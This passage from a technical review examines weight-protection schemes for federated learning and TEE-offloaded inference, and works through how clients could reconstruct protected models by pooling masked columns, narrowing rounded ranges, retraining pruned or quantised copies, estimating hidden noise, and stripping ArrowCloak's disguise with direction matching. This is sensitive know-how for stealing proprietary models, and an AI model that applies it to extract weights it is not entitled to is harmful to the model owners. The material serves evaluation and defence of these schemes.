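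Adding masks to four-bit rounding widens the gap between the owner's model and the client's copy, but it also substantially weakens the owner's model. With mask shares of 0.2, the client's copy loses 8.25 points compared with rounding alone and the owner's model loses 4.16, about half a point for every point the client loses. Removing another bit lowers the owner's score by only about an eighth of a point for every point the client loses, so an owner who wants a wider gap should usually round more coarsely before hiding more columns.

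At two bits, the client's copy scored seven points higher with masks than without. Hiding a fifth of the columns is unlikely to have caused this. A more likely explanation is that the two runs used different numbers of clients. The masked run had five clients, all of which trained in every round, but Xu and colleagues do not say how many the unmasked run had. They also ran the masked version with 25 clients, where the owner's model scored 52.14 and the client's copy 24.74. If the unmasked run also had 25, the masks widened the gap between the two models by almost six points instead of narrowing it.

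The ablation also lists the unprotected model's scores, including 56.88 BLEU, where the owner's scores for the masked two-bit run should be. The table above uses 56.20, which Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for the same run.

A separate comparison of mask shares has a more serious labelling problem. Xu and colleagues label the whole comparison two-bit, but its results with the server and client shares both at 0.1, and both at 0.2, match the four-bit results above on all five measures. The proxy scores for a third setting match those of the four-bit run with no masks, so most of the comparison is probably four-bit. Even then, one result makes little sense: with a server share of 0.2, raising the client share from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the proxy score from 27.23 to 40.64. The conference version, published in November 2025, has the same figures as the August preprint.

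If the other results are also four-bit, the gap is 7.07 points with a 10% server mask alone and 6.95 with a 10% client mask alone, both narrower than the 8.05 with no masks. Using both masks gives 9.05 in the ablation, but what looks like the same setting gives 6.80 in the comparison of bit widths. Differences between runs therefore seem to be at least as large as any effect of 10% masks, and there are no repeated runs or margins of error to separate the two. 20% masks probably do have a real effect, but measuring it would take more runs.

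The single-mask results suggest that restoring untrained columns causes little harm. The owner's model scored 54.57 with only the server mask, which requires restoration, and 54.67 with only the client mask, which does not.

The server mask can still be useful, because its main purpose is to limit collusion, which the BLEU gap does not measure. What clients can do with the columns they receive, especially over several rounds, is a separate question.

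### Fewer clients and larger models

FedQSN works best for the owner when a few clients each have plenty of data. Xu and colleagues compared a setup with five clients that all train in every round to one with 25 clients, five of which train in each round. Both setups used two-bit quantisation and mask shares of 0.1.

| Clients | Unprotected | FedQSN, global | FedQSN, proxy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
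| 5 of 5 in each round | 56.88 | 56.20 | 40.02 | 16.18 |
| 5 of 25 in each round | 55.61 | 52.14 | 24.74 | 27.40 |

With five clients, the owner's model loses only 0.68 BLEU points, while the client's copy is 16 points worse. The owner's model also stays within half a point of the unprotected one on METEOR and ROUGE-L. This is the most encouraging result for a company that works with a handful of hospitals, and it suggests that two-bit rounding need not be too harsh. As with FedLPP, the gap between the owner's model and the client's copy is narrower than with 25 clients.

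The amount of training may explain much of the difference. With 25 clients, each has roughly 1,700 training examples and trains about twice in ten rounds, while with five clients, each has 8,400 and trains ten times. For the same number of local passes, the five clients therefore do five times as much training in total. The unprotected model loses only 1.27 points with less training, while FedQSN's loses 4.06. This may be because rounded weights give noisier corrections, which take more training to average out. A longer run might recover some of that loss.

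The two-bit result in the comparison of bit widths comes from this 25-client run, so it should be compared with the unprotected score of 55.61, not the 56.40 printed with it. With that correction, the owner loses 3.47 points rather than 4.26.

Xu and colleagues also tested four larger models on E2E, again with two bits and mask shares of 0.1. The largest was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024 with eight billion weights.

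| Model | Global BLEU | Proxy BLEU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55.70 | 38.26 | 17.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.19 | 40.52 | 15.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.25 | 39.46 | 16.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.45 | 38.59 | 17.86 |

The gap is about the same at every size, so the method does not seem to fail as models grow. The task is too easy to show much else, since describing a restaurant in a sentence does not require most of what an eight-billion-weight model can do. Llama 3.1 8B scored less than a point above GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with a fifth as many weights. Xu and colleagues also give no unprotected scores for any of the four. These tests cannot show whether training through a two-bit proxy damages the model's other abilities, such as reasoning about a patient's symptoms, which an owner would want to know.

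It is also unclear how much of the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the clients trained. All the experiments ran on one server with four consumer graphics cards and a total of 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. According to Dettmers and colleagues, ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a 65-billion-weight model needs more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 gigabytes per billion weights. At that rate, Llama 3.1 8B would need all 96 gigabytes. Xu and colleagues may have used a training method that needs less memory or trained only some of the weights, but they do not describe doing either.

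FedQSN requires clients to transfer much more data than FedLPP, which exchanges only adapters after the first download. A two-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 2.1 gigabytes, including the scale factor for each block, compared with 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. The server sends a new copy to each chosen client in every round. Quantisation reduces only the size of the download. If the clients train every weight and return the changes at 16 bits, each upload is about 16 gigabytes.

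### Similarity between the two sets of weights

Besides comparing scores, Xu and colleagues measured how closely the proxy's weights resemble the owner's. They treated each model's weights as a single vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For GPT-2 Medium at two bits, the similarity was 0.805 with FedQSN and 0.995 with FedLPP. They take the lower similarity as evidence that FedQSN protects the model better.

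The comparison is fair for an owner whose whole model is secret, but not for one who, as in FedLPP, needs to hide only the adapter. FedLPP gives clients the exact base model, which makes up nearly all of the weights being compared, so the similarity would be close to 1 however well the method hid the adapter. If the adapter's weights follow a bell curve, FedLPP's two-bit rounding would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.81 between the true adapter and the client's copy, almost the same as FedQSN's figure for the whole model.

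A lower cosine also doesn't necessarily mean a worse copy. In the four-weight example above, the client's row has a cosine of 0.90 with the owner's at two bits and 0.93 at four. That difference is small, although the proxies produced at those two bit widths scored 23 BLEU points apart. Hiding 19% of the columns without rounding would also lower the cosine to about 0.9, if those columns are typical. Yet in the ablation, a client with that much missing had a copy that scored less than one BLEU point below the owner's model.

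## What clients could recover from masked and quantised models

The case for FedLPP and FedQSN rests almost entirely on how much better the owner's best model performs than the best proxy. Xu and colleagues mention "proxy models reconstructed by adversaries" when they discuss their masks, but they describe no reconstruction, and the scores they refer to are those of ordinary proxies. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues tested an attacker who combines proxies or trains one further.

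Neither paper states whether the proxy was scored before or after a client's local training, which takes one, three or five passes over its records. The wording suggests before, since Zhu and colleagues define the proxy as the rounded matrices that the server computes, and Xu and colleagues compare the owner's model with the "client-received" one. One FedQSN result also suggests that scoring came before training. In the two-bit run with 25 clients, the proxy scored 0.35 on NIST and the owner's model 6.45. A model that had just trained on some 1,700 restaurant descriptions would probably have scored higher than the proxy did, unless the rounding had damaged it too badly for a few passes to help.

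If the scores do come from before local training, every participating client probably finished the round with a better copy than the published tables show. If they come from after it, the gaps are stronger evidence than they appear, because the clients had already begun to repair the damage.

### Columns collected over several rounds

Neither the FedQSN paper nor its appendix works out how much a client sees over several rounds, but the shares that the server mask ($p_1$) and the client masks ($p_2$) hide are enough to calculate it. A column outside the server mask stays unseen after $m$ rounds only if the client mask happens to cover it every time, which has probability $p_2^m$. The share of columns the client has seen is therefore

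$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2^m)$$

This assumes that the server draws each client mask independently. If $c$ clients pool their copies and each has taken part in $m$ rounds, the exponent becomes $cm$, the total number of copies.

| Copies collected | Masks of 10% | Masks of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 64% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 89.91% | 79.36% |
| No limit | 90% | 80% |

With 10% masks, a client that receives a second copy of the model can see nine tenths of the columns that the client mask hid in the first. In the experiments with five clients, each client received ten copies and so almost certainly saw every column outside the server mask. With 25 clients, each took part about twice.

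A client can tell which columns are missing. At two bits, rounding turns about 87% of normally distributed weights to zero, so a single zero could come from either rounding or masking. But a column in GPT-2 Medium has at least 1,024 weights, and the chance of rounding them all to zero is about one in $10^{62}$, so the client can treat any column of zeros as masked. The client can also undo the scaling without knowing the mask shares, by counting the columns that remain. If 81% are present, the server has divided the weights by about 0.81.

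Columns from different rounds don't fit together perfectly because the weights change between rounds, and neither paper reports by how much. An old column is probably still a much better guess than zeros.

Colluding clients can avoid this problem because all the proxies in one round come from the same version of the owner's model. Two hospitals that compare their copies from a single round have 89.1% of the columns without drift, and five have 89.999%.

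If the coalition includes every client that took part in a round, it knows every update and can calculate exactly how far each weight moved. If the server keeps its own precise weights, as the paper's text describes, the clients still don't know the weights' starting values. If the owner follows the pseudocode instead, the clients can average the trained proxies themselves and recover the owner's trained weights exactly in every column outside the server mask.

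### Narrowing the range of a rounded weight

A client that sees a column receives rounded values, so it does not learn the exact weights. Each rounded value gives a range that must contain the true weight, and combining ranges from two different copies can narrow the possible values.

With four bits, the server rounds each weight to a whole number of units from −7 to 7, where a unit is a seventh of the largest weight in the block. If the true weight is 0.30 and the largest weight in its block is 1.0, the true weight is 2.1 units and the server sends 2. The client can work out that the true weight was between 1.5 and 2.5 units, or 0.214 to 0.357. If the largest weight is 0.8 instead, the same 0.30 is 2.625 units, the server sends 3, and the range is 0.286 to 0.400. A client with both copies knows that the weight is between 0.286 and 0.357, which is half the width of the first range.

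The client masks change which weight is largest in a block from one copy to another. If the server flattens each matrix row by row, as most software does, a block of 256 weights spans 256 columns, and in one round out of ten a 10% client mask hides the column with the largest weight. The second-largest weight then sets the scale, which the client needs to use the block, so the client also learns that weight exactly. Among five clients in the same round, there is a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9^5 - 0.1^5$) that some have the largest weight and others lack it. If FedQSN used no client masks, all five would receive identical proxies and learn nothing by comparing them, so the masks give colluders extra information about the rounded weights.

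The example exaggerates the usual effect. In a block of 256 normally distributed weights, the second-largest is typically about a tenth smaller than the largest, not a fifth. At four bits, a drop of a tenth would give about a fifth of the weights in the block a different whole number and make their ranges much narrower. The other ranges would shrink only a little or not at all. At two bits, only about 4% of the weights would get a different whole number. Narrowing is therefore mainly a threat at four bits, where the client's copy is already fairly good.

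The calculation assumes that the server rounds to the nearest value by the printed formula, that the client has undone the scaling from the masks, and that the true weight is the same in both copies. The last assumption holds within a round but not across rounds. Suppose the weight was 0.28 and the largest in its block was 0.8, and training then raised them to 0.30 and 1.0. The two copies give ranges of 0.171 to 0.286 and 0.214 to 0.357, which overlap between 0.214 and 0.286, but the current weight is outside the overlap. A careful client would widen the older range to allow for drift, so combining the copies would narrow the estimate less.

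Drift can also help a client that knows how far a weight has drifted. Suppose a coalition knows from its own updates that a weight has risen by exactly 0.02, and the largest weight in the block stays at 1.0. If the rounded value changes from 2 to 3, the weight has just crossed 0.357, so it started between 0.337 and 0.357. This narrows the range of possible starting values from 0.143 to 0.02. The same method would work against FedLPP, which has no masks and sends every client in a round the same rounded adapter. But a coalition of all the hospitals would hardly need it there, because the base model is public and they could train an adapter together with ordinary FedAvg, without the company.

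### Columns under the server mask

The server mask is the only part of FedQSN that permanently limits what clients see, however many of them collude. But the columns it hides end up with their original values. If the owner started from a public base model, a client can find the columns that are zero in every copy, download the base model and fill them in exactly.

That was the case in all of Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the server mask kept nothing secret. The mask would also protect little if the company had first fine-tuned the public model privately, because a client would lack only the changes that fine-tuning made to a tenth of the columns. Later work on disguised weights uses the public base model in more elaborate attacks.

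If the owner's model is entirely private, the mask keeps a tenth of the columns permanently secret. This may not protect the model much, since masking alone did little to widen the performance gap.

### What cosine similarity leaves out

Xu and colleagues' other evidence is that FedQSN's proxy has a cosine similarity of 0.805 with the owner's model. Masking alone accounts for much of the distance from 1. Suppose that all the columns of $W$ have the same length as vectors, and the client receives a share $s$ of them exactly. The inner product of the two sets of weights is $s\|W\|^2$, and the length of the client's copy is $\sqrt{s}\,\|W\|$, so

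$$\cos = \frac{s\,\|W\|^2}{\|W\| \cdot \sqrt{s}\,\|W\|} = \sqrt{s}$$

Scaling up the surviving columns makes no difference, because it cancels. With 19% of the columns missing, the cosine is $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 0.9.

The published figure is for a single proxy. Ignoring rounding and drift, a client that combined the columns from two rounds would raise the masking part of the similarity from 0.9 to $\sqrt{0.891}$, or 0.944. Without the hidden columns, it could reach at most 0.949.

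A perfect copy can have a low cosine similarity to the original, because reordering the units inside a feed-forward block, along with the weights leading in and out of them, doesn't change the model's answers. A thief who shuffled the units in a perfect copy could bring the cosine similarity for those weights close to zero. Cosine similarity is a reasonable measure for an owner who wants to hide exact values, but an owner worried about competition needs to know how well the copy works, and how well it would work after more training.

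### How quickly pruned models recover

Engineers who compress models and want them to work again have produced plenty of evidence on the second question. Their work applies here because pruning a model does much the same damage as masking it.

Repairing the worst damage can take only minutes. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) set the smallest half of the weights in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to zero. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose to 1,090, a level at which the model was useless. They then trained a small LoRA adapter for 200 steps on 256 snippets of web text, about 33,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Perplexity fell to 27, compared with about 12 for the original model. Measured by loss, this repaired roughly four fifths of the damage. A similar run took about two minutes on one GPU.

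They also tried training the damaged model to imitate the original, and found no consistent benefit. This matters for theft because a client doesn't have the original to imitate.

The order of the compression steps also mattered. When Nema and colleagues rounded models to four bits and then pruned them, all 16 combinations collapsed, including the eight that received recovery training. Pruning first and then rounding gave working models, and FedQSN's server follows the same order, masking before it rounds.

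The remaining damage is much harder to repair with so little data. *OPTIMA* (2025) describes fine-tuning half-pruned models on 128 samples of web text. The largest gain was 0.17 percentage points, on a one-billion-weight model, which then began to overfit. A three-billion-weight model gained nothing. These models had lost less to begin with, because the pruning methods had carefully chosen which weights to remove. A little text seems to be enough to make a broken model coherent again, but not to restore the knowledge that a coherent model has lost.

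In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the situation of a client with few records. They pruned LLaMA-7B heavily and trained LoRA adapters on 100 examples from the target task. The table shows average percentage accuracy on four question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| Weights removed | Pruned | After training on 100 examples | Original |
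|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, one by one | 55.3 | 58.0 | 64.7 |
| Two in every four | 53.8 | 59.2 | 64.7 |
| 40%, in whole rows or columns | 55.7 | 56.2 | 64.7 |

Training recovered half of the lost performance in the best case, but only about a twentieth when the pruning had removed whole structures, as FedQSN's masks do. With more general training data and lighter pruning of 20%, LoRA recovered 37% of the lost performance, raising the average score over seven tasks from 57.5 to 58.5, compared with 60.0 for the original model. Feng and colleagues' own method did much better than LoRA, but a client could not use it because it compares the pruned model's internal signals with the original's.

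FedQSN hides columns at random, whereas these methods remove the weights that seem least important. Random removal should do more harm at first, but the difference may not last. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that with a quarter of Llama-3-8B removed, two methods of choosing what to remove reached similar scores after ten passes over each task's training data. With half removed, the better method kept its lead. According to *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), the choice of which weights to remove matters less as models grow, but the repair method in that paper matches the original model's outputs piece by piece, so it again requires the original.

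A richer thief could retrain the model on a large public collection. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, measured how much the surviving weights help with such retraining. They trained an eight-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, made its layers narrower until about half the weights were left, and retrained it on another 50 billion. It averaged 66.3% on eight tests. A model of the same reduced size that started from random weights scored 59.9% after the same 50 billion tokens, and 67.5% after 250 billion. Starting from the surviving half of the weights therefore helped almost as much as training on an extra 200 billion tokens. When they removed 81% of the weights, the remaining weights gave no advantage over random ones.

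How much a client can recover also depends on the text used for retraining. *COMPACT* (2025) describes retraining a small Qwen model on 900 million tokens after 35% of its weights had been removed. Educational web pages did not improve its scores on MMLU or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the same amount of text written by the original model improved every score. A hospital that can query the company's finished model can collect such text.

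### How quickly rounded models recover

How much clients could recover depends heavily on the bit width. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that the best current methods lose almost nothing at four bits. At two bits, ordinary methods that round each weight separately fall to about 29% on seven question-answering tests, no better than guessing. FedQSN's rounding is cruder than the best four-bit methods, but a four-bit proxy has probably lost little that is hard to repair.

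A two-bit model can still be very good. In *E8-QAT*, Lei, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-bit version of a 35-billion-weight Qwen model that matched the full-precision one on average over four tasks. Sukthanker and colleagues reached 63.8% with a two-bit version of Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-weight model that scores 71.0% at full precision. But most of this success came from choosing the rounded values well, by rounding weights in groups with access to the original model. The two-bit Phi-4-mini scored 61.8% before any further training. The training, which used the original as a teacher and fitted on a single data-centre GPU, added two points. A client receives a model that has already been badly rounded and can't choose better values.

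In *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) quantised nearly half the weights of Qwen3-4B to two bits, left the rest at full precision, and trained LoRA adapters on 10,000 texts written by the original model. Quantising lowered the MMLU score from 68.3% to 24.5%, and training raised it to 60.5%. On a short mathematics test, the score fell from 56.3% to 1.5% and recovered to only 27.8%. The adapters learned to match the original model's next-token probabilities, but an owner's public interface may return only the chosen words, which carry much less information.

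*CLoQ* (Deng, 2025) also shows the advantage of having the original weights. Its adapters for two-bit models worked best when their starting values came from comparing the original and rounded weights. But training helps quantised models more generally. *LoTA-QAF* (2025) reports improvements of up to 17% for a two-bit, 32-billion-weight Qwen model, and notes that 16-bit adapters are particularly useful for teaching heavily rounded models a specific task.

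Recovering general abilities can take a very large amount of text. *ParetoQ* (2025) reports that further training stops helping three-bit and four-bit models after about 10 billion tokens, and models at two bits or fewer after about 30 billion. Those models started from full-precision weights, so a client with only a rounded copy might need more.

### What this means for a client with little data

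None of these experiments attacked a FedLPP or FedQSN proxy, and some of the differences would make recovery easier for a client while others would make it harder. The engineers could usually use the original model to choose what to remove, set the rounded values or guide the training. A client doesn't have the original, but if the owner started from a public base model, the client could use that as a rough teacher model.

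On the other hand, the engineers wanted to keep the model small, so they left the missing weights at zero or the rounded ones fixed, and often trained only an adapter. A thief can fill in the missing columns, train every weight at full precision and use as much memory as they like. Published recovery results may therefore understate what a thief could do with the same data.

A hospital with a hundred suitable records could probably do little to repair a two-bit proxy from those records alone. But each of the five clients in the FedLPP and FedQSN experiments had about 8,400 examples of a narrow task, and a client with enough computing power could also train on free public text. Nor would a client need to recover every ability, since a model that drafts discharge letters can be useful even if it can't solve mathematics problems, one of the abilities that two-bit rounding damages most.

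The risk thus depends heavily on the bit width. At four bits, a few hours of ordinary fine-tuning might close much of the remaining gap. At two bits across the whole model, restoring broad abilities without the original model appears to require extensive training, but how much training one narrow skill would need is unknown.

### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would begin with a secret model. The experimenters could fine-tune an open model on private data, or train a small one from scratch, then run FedLPP or FedQSN on it and save everything each client receives. They would score every proxy when it arrives and again after the client's normal training.

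Next they would attack it, giving one attacker only the last proxy, another all the proxies that a single client received, and a third the pooled copies of several clients. The second and third would first assemble the columns and narrow the ranges. Each of the three would then train on its own records until its score on held-out records stopped improving, and repeat the attempt with added public text and with answers from the finished model.

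The test also needs a comparison with a client that never joined, which both papers lack. *Small LLMs* sets a good example by training the pruned model and a fresh one on the same text. Here, the client that never joined would train the best available public model on the same records with the same computing power. Suppose the owner's model scores 56, the proxy 40 on arrival and 53 after the client trains it, and the public model 51 after the same training. The published gap would be 16 points, but the owner's real lead over the trained proxy would be three, and the client would have gained only two points by using the proxy instead of the public model.

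The experimenters should plot each attacker's score against the computing power it used, to show how much an attacker needs to match the owner's model. They should also repeat each run several times to measure chance variation, and test general abilities as well as restaurant descriptions. For a model the size of GPT-2 Medium, training on the client's own records would fit on the four consumer graphics cards that Xu and colleagues used.

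## Reversible disguises for weights and the attacks on them

Masking and rounding make the clients' gradients less accurate, because the clients train a different model from the owner's. A disguise that the server can reverse would avoid this loss of accuracy. The server would alter the weights using secret numbers, the clients would compute gradients on the altered weights, and the server would use the same numbers to recover the gradient for the true weights.

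Yang, Feng and colleagues (2020) designed such a scheme in *An Accuracy-Lossless Perturbation Method for Defending Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*. They wanted to stop clients from learning about each other's records, for example when an insurance company trains a model with subsidiaries that compete with one another. Because the method hides the true weights from the clients, an owner might hope that it also prevents theft.

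### Scalings that cancel and noise that does not

The method is for networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. The server can therefore multiply all the weights leading into a neuron by a secret positive number and divide all the weights leading out of it by the same number without changing the network's answers.

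The server also adds noise to the last layer. For a network with one hidden layer, the disguised weights are

$$\widehat{W}^{(1)}_{ij} = r_i\, W^{(1)}_{ij}, \qquad \widehat{W}^{(2)}_{ij} = \frac{W^{(2)}_{ij}}{r_j} + \gamma_i a_i$$

where each hidden neuron has its own secret scaling $r$. The server tells the clients the numbers $a_i$, one for each output, but keeps $\gamma_i$ secret. It draws new numbers for every round.

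An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and its inputs are 1 and 2. The server chooses scalings of 2 and 0.5, and sets $a = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| | True network | Scalings only | Scalings and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into neuron 1 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| Weights into neuron 2 | 0.6, −0.1 | 0.3, −0.05 | 0.3, −0.05 |
| Hidden outputs | 1.0, 0.4 | 2.0, 0.2 | 2.0, 0.2 |
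| Weights into the output | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.25, 2.0 | 0.55, 2.3 |
| Output | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.56 |

With the scalings alone, the output is still 0.9. The noise adds $\gamma a = 0.3$ to both weights leading to the output. The hidden outputs sum to 2.2, so the output rises by $0.3 \times 2.2 = 0.66$ and the client sees 1.56.

Now suppose that the correct answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The true network's error is −0.1, so the gradient for its two output weights is −0.1 × (1.0, 0.4) = (−0.10, −0.04). The client sees an error of +0.56 and computes 0.56 × (2.0, 0.2) = (1.12, 0.112), which points the wrong way. To let the server correct this, the client also returns its hidden outputs multiplied by their sum and by $a$, which gives (2.64, 0.264). The server then does three things:

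1. It multiplies the extra numbers by $\gamma$, which gives (1.32, 0.132).
2. It subtracts them from the client's gradient, which leaves (−0.20, −0.02).
3. It divides by the scalings, 2 and 0.5, and gets (−0.10, −0.04), the true gradient.

The hidden layer's weights need one more correction of the same kind. The secret numbers are the same for every record in a round, so the server can correct the clients' average gradient instead of each client's gradient. Yang and colleagues prove that the recovery is exact, and in their experiments the disguise did not reduce accuracy.

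It does use more bandwidth. If $\gamma$ takes $m$ different values across the outputs, each client returns about $m + 2$ model-sized sets of numbers instead of one. For a classifier with ten categories and a separate secret for each, that is about twelve times the usual upload. The clients also have to report after every gradient step, rather than after many steps as in FedAvg, because the scalings would distort the steps taken between reports. If the server doubles a weight, the client's gradient for it is half the true one. Undoing the doubling halves the step again, so the true weight would move a quarter as far as it should.

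The method also does not carry over directly to language models. GPT-2, for example, uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, and doubling that function's input does not exactly double its output. The correction also relies on squared error, in which the noise enters the gradient in a simple way. Language models usually train on a loss that passes the outputs through exponentials, and subtracting a multiple of known numbers would not remove the noise from its gradient.

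### How much the noise hides from a client

The scalings hide the values of the weights, but a competitor doesn't need those values, because the scaled network gives the same answers as the original. A client that removed the output noise would therefore have a perfect working copy. To remove the noise, it needs only $\gamma$, which is at most one secret number per output.

A client with labelled records could estimate $\gamma$. It knows $a$ and can add up the hidden outputs for each record, so it can try different values of $\gamma$ and keep the one that gives the best predictions. The true value is among the candidates, so the client's copy will fit its records at least as well as the owner's model does. In the example, the single record gives an estimate of 0.56 / (2.2 × 0.6) = 0.42, while the true value is 0.5, and more records would usually bring the estimate closer. For a classifier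 with ten categories, the client must estimate at most ten numbers, which a few hundred records should allow. Drawing new noise in every round does not prevent this, because the client can solve each round separately.

This follows from the published equations, and is not a report of a tested attack. Yang and colleagues give two security proofs, but neither rules it out. The first shows that infinitely many combinations of weights and noise could have produced the disguised weights, but for any given output noise, all of these combinations give the same answers. The second shows that a client cannot work out a record's true prediction from the disguised prediction alone. It does not consider a client that compares many predictions with known labels.

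The scalings are a real obstacle for a client that wants the exact weights, but they don't change the direction of the weights into neuron 1. Those weights are (0.4, 0.3) before the disguise and (0.8, 0.6) after it, so the vector they form is twice as long but points the same way. Attackers have used this property to undo disguises in a different setting.

### Disguises for a model on someone else's machine

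Most tests of disguised weights concern a company that has fine-tuned a public base model and wants to run it on a customer's computer. The customer's machine contains a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. The TEE therefore passes the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor. Because the customer can inspect that processor, the TEE gives it only disguised weights and corrects each result it returns.

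Designers have used four main disguises:

| Disguise | Change to the weight matrix | How the TEE corrects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the columns | Shuffles the results back |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides by that number |
| Sparse mask | Alters a small share of the weights | Works out the effect of those few changes and subtracts it |
| Low-rank noise | Adds multiples of one or a few secret columns | Multiplies the input by the secret columns and subtracts |

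Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the matrix far better, but the TEE would then have to multiply the input by a full matrix of noise, which is as much work as the multiplication it was meant to avoid. Every disguise that saves work therefore has some simple structure that an attacker can look for.

This setup only runs inference, so the weights stay fixed and nobody computes gradients. The TEE corrects the result of every multiplication that uses disguised weights. A client in ordinary federated learning has no TEE. If the server sent it a model with shuffled columns and added noise, the client's gradients would be useless unless the changes cancelled between layers or the server could correct for them later. The attacks below are evidence of how much disguised weights reveal, but they do not test any training scheme.

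The attacker, whether a customer or a client, sees every disguised weight at full precision, knows the model's design and may know which public base model the owner started from. Clients often have more data, however. In these studies the customer typically has labelled examples amounting to less than 1% of the original training set, whereas one of five hospitals might hold a fifth of it.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested one example of each of five ways to divide a model between the TEE and the outside. The TEE hid the last layer, the first four layers, the largest 1% of the weights, a random fifth of the layers, or all the ReLU layers. In the last two cases, the scheme also disguised the weights left outside. The attackers initialized a copy with whatever the scheme exposed and trained it on the protected model's answers.

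The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as a copy made with the whole model hidden. With no protection, the figure was 4.24, so the thief kept roughly 85 to 90% of the advantage of having every weight. No single setting worked well in all cases either, because the share of the model that the TEE had to hide varied by model and dataset.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues blame owners' practice of fine-tuning the whole model before deciding what to hide, which could leave traces of the private data anywhere in it. With their method, TEESlice, the owner decides what to hide before training. The owner keeps the public base model frozen, trains small private additions, and puts all of those in the TEE. Attackers then did no better than when the TEE hid the whole model, and TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the computation. FedLPP similarly confines the owner's secret to an adapter,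 but it has to send clients a version of that adapter because they train it.

### ArrowMatch: comparing directions with a public base model

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so most columns of weights still point in almost the same direction as in the public base model. Scaling a column doesn't change its direction, and shuffling the columns only changes their order. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) used this to break five widely used disguises. Its attack, ArrowMatch, pairs each disguised column with the public model's column closest to it in direction.

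Suppose a column of the public model is (3, 4, 1), and fine-tuning has changed it to (3.1, 3.9, 1.2). The owner doubles it to (6.2, 7.8, 2.4) and moves it to a secret position. Its cosine similarity is 0.999 with the original public column, but only 0.11 with a different public column such as (4, −3, 2). The attacker can therefore match the disguised column to its public counterpart. After restoring the order of the columns, the attacker can estimate their lengths before scaling by training on a few of the protected model's answers.

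Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, that changes the directions too. Each disguised column is

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

where $w_i$ is the true column, $p_i$ is a secret scaling, and $q_i$ says how much to add of a secret column $v$. ArrowCloak then shuffles the columns. The same $v$ serves for the whole matrix, so the TEE needs only one extra multiplication by a single column to correct the result.

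In the example, let $v$ lie along the third coordinate, and suppose ArrowCloak adds $100v$ to the doubled column, giving (6.2, 7.8, 102.4). The cosine similarity with the correct public column falls to 0.29, and with the wrong one it rises to 0.37, so ArrowMatch would choose the wrong column. In tests, ArrowCloak reduced the attack's success almost to that of a thief who cannot see any weights. Wang and colleagues report that on a real device, ArrowCloak cut total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with running everything in the TEE.

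### Removing ArrowCloak's noise

ArrowCloak is vulnerable because it adds a multiple of the same vector $v$ to every column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that an attacker can find $v$ and remove it. The multiples are large and vary between columns, so the columns differ far more along $v$ than along any other direction. Singular value decomposition, which ScaleOT uses to compress weights, finds this direction at once. In every layer measured in three models, the estimate was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction.

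The attacker then ignores that direction in both the public and the disguised columns. In the example, this means dropping the third coordinate, which leaves (6.2, 7.8) to compare with (3, 4) and (4, −3). It is again clear that (3, 4) is the match. An algorithm pairs all the columns at once so that no two have the same partner.

To recover the weights, the attacker finds the scaling and the amount of noise that best fit each disguised column. The best fit for this column is a scaling of 1.992 and noise of 100.408. Subtracting the noise and dividing by the scaling gives (3.11, 3.92, 1.00), while the true values are (3.1, 3.9, 1.2). The attacker has recovered most of the private fine-tuning. The exception is the third coordinate, where the attacker cannot separate the owner's changes from the noise and gets the public value instead.

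A loss along one direction out of hundreds hardly matters. Liu and colleagues attacked six fine-tuned models without asking them a single question or using any labelled data. These are the four with standard scores:

| Model and task | Columns matched | Owner's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, classifying photographs | 99.95% | 92.4 | 90.8 | 94.4% |
| BERT-base, judging film reviews | 100% | 91.6 | 91.9 | 99.5% |
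| GPT-2, judging film reviews | 100% | 90.8 | 91.1 | 97.9% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.6 | 87.6 | 98.4% |

The other two were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, adapted with LoRA to draw jewellery and emoji. The attack matched essentially all the columns, and the recovered emoji generator drew the same main subjects as the original, with different details. The whole attack on BERT-base took less than 12 seconds. All these models are small by current standards, but the method needs only standard matrix operations, and the analysis suggests it should find $v$ more accurately in wider matrices.

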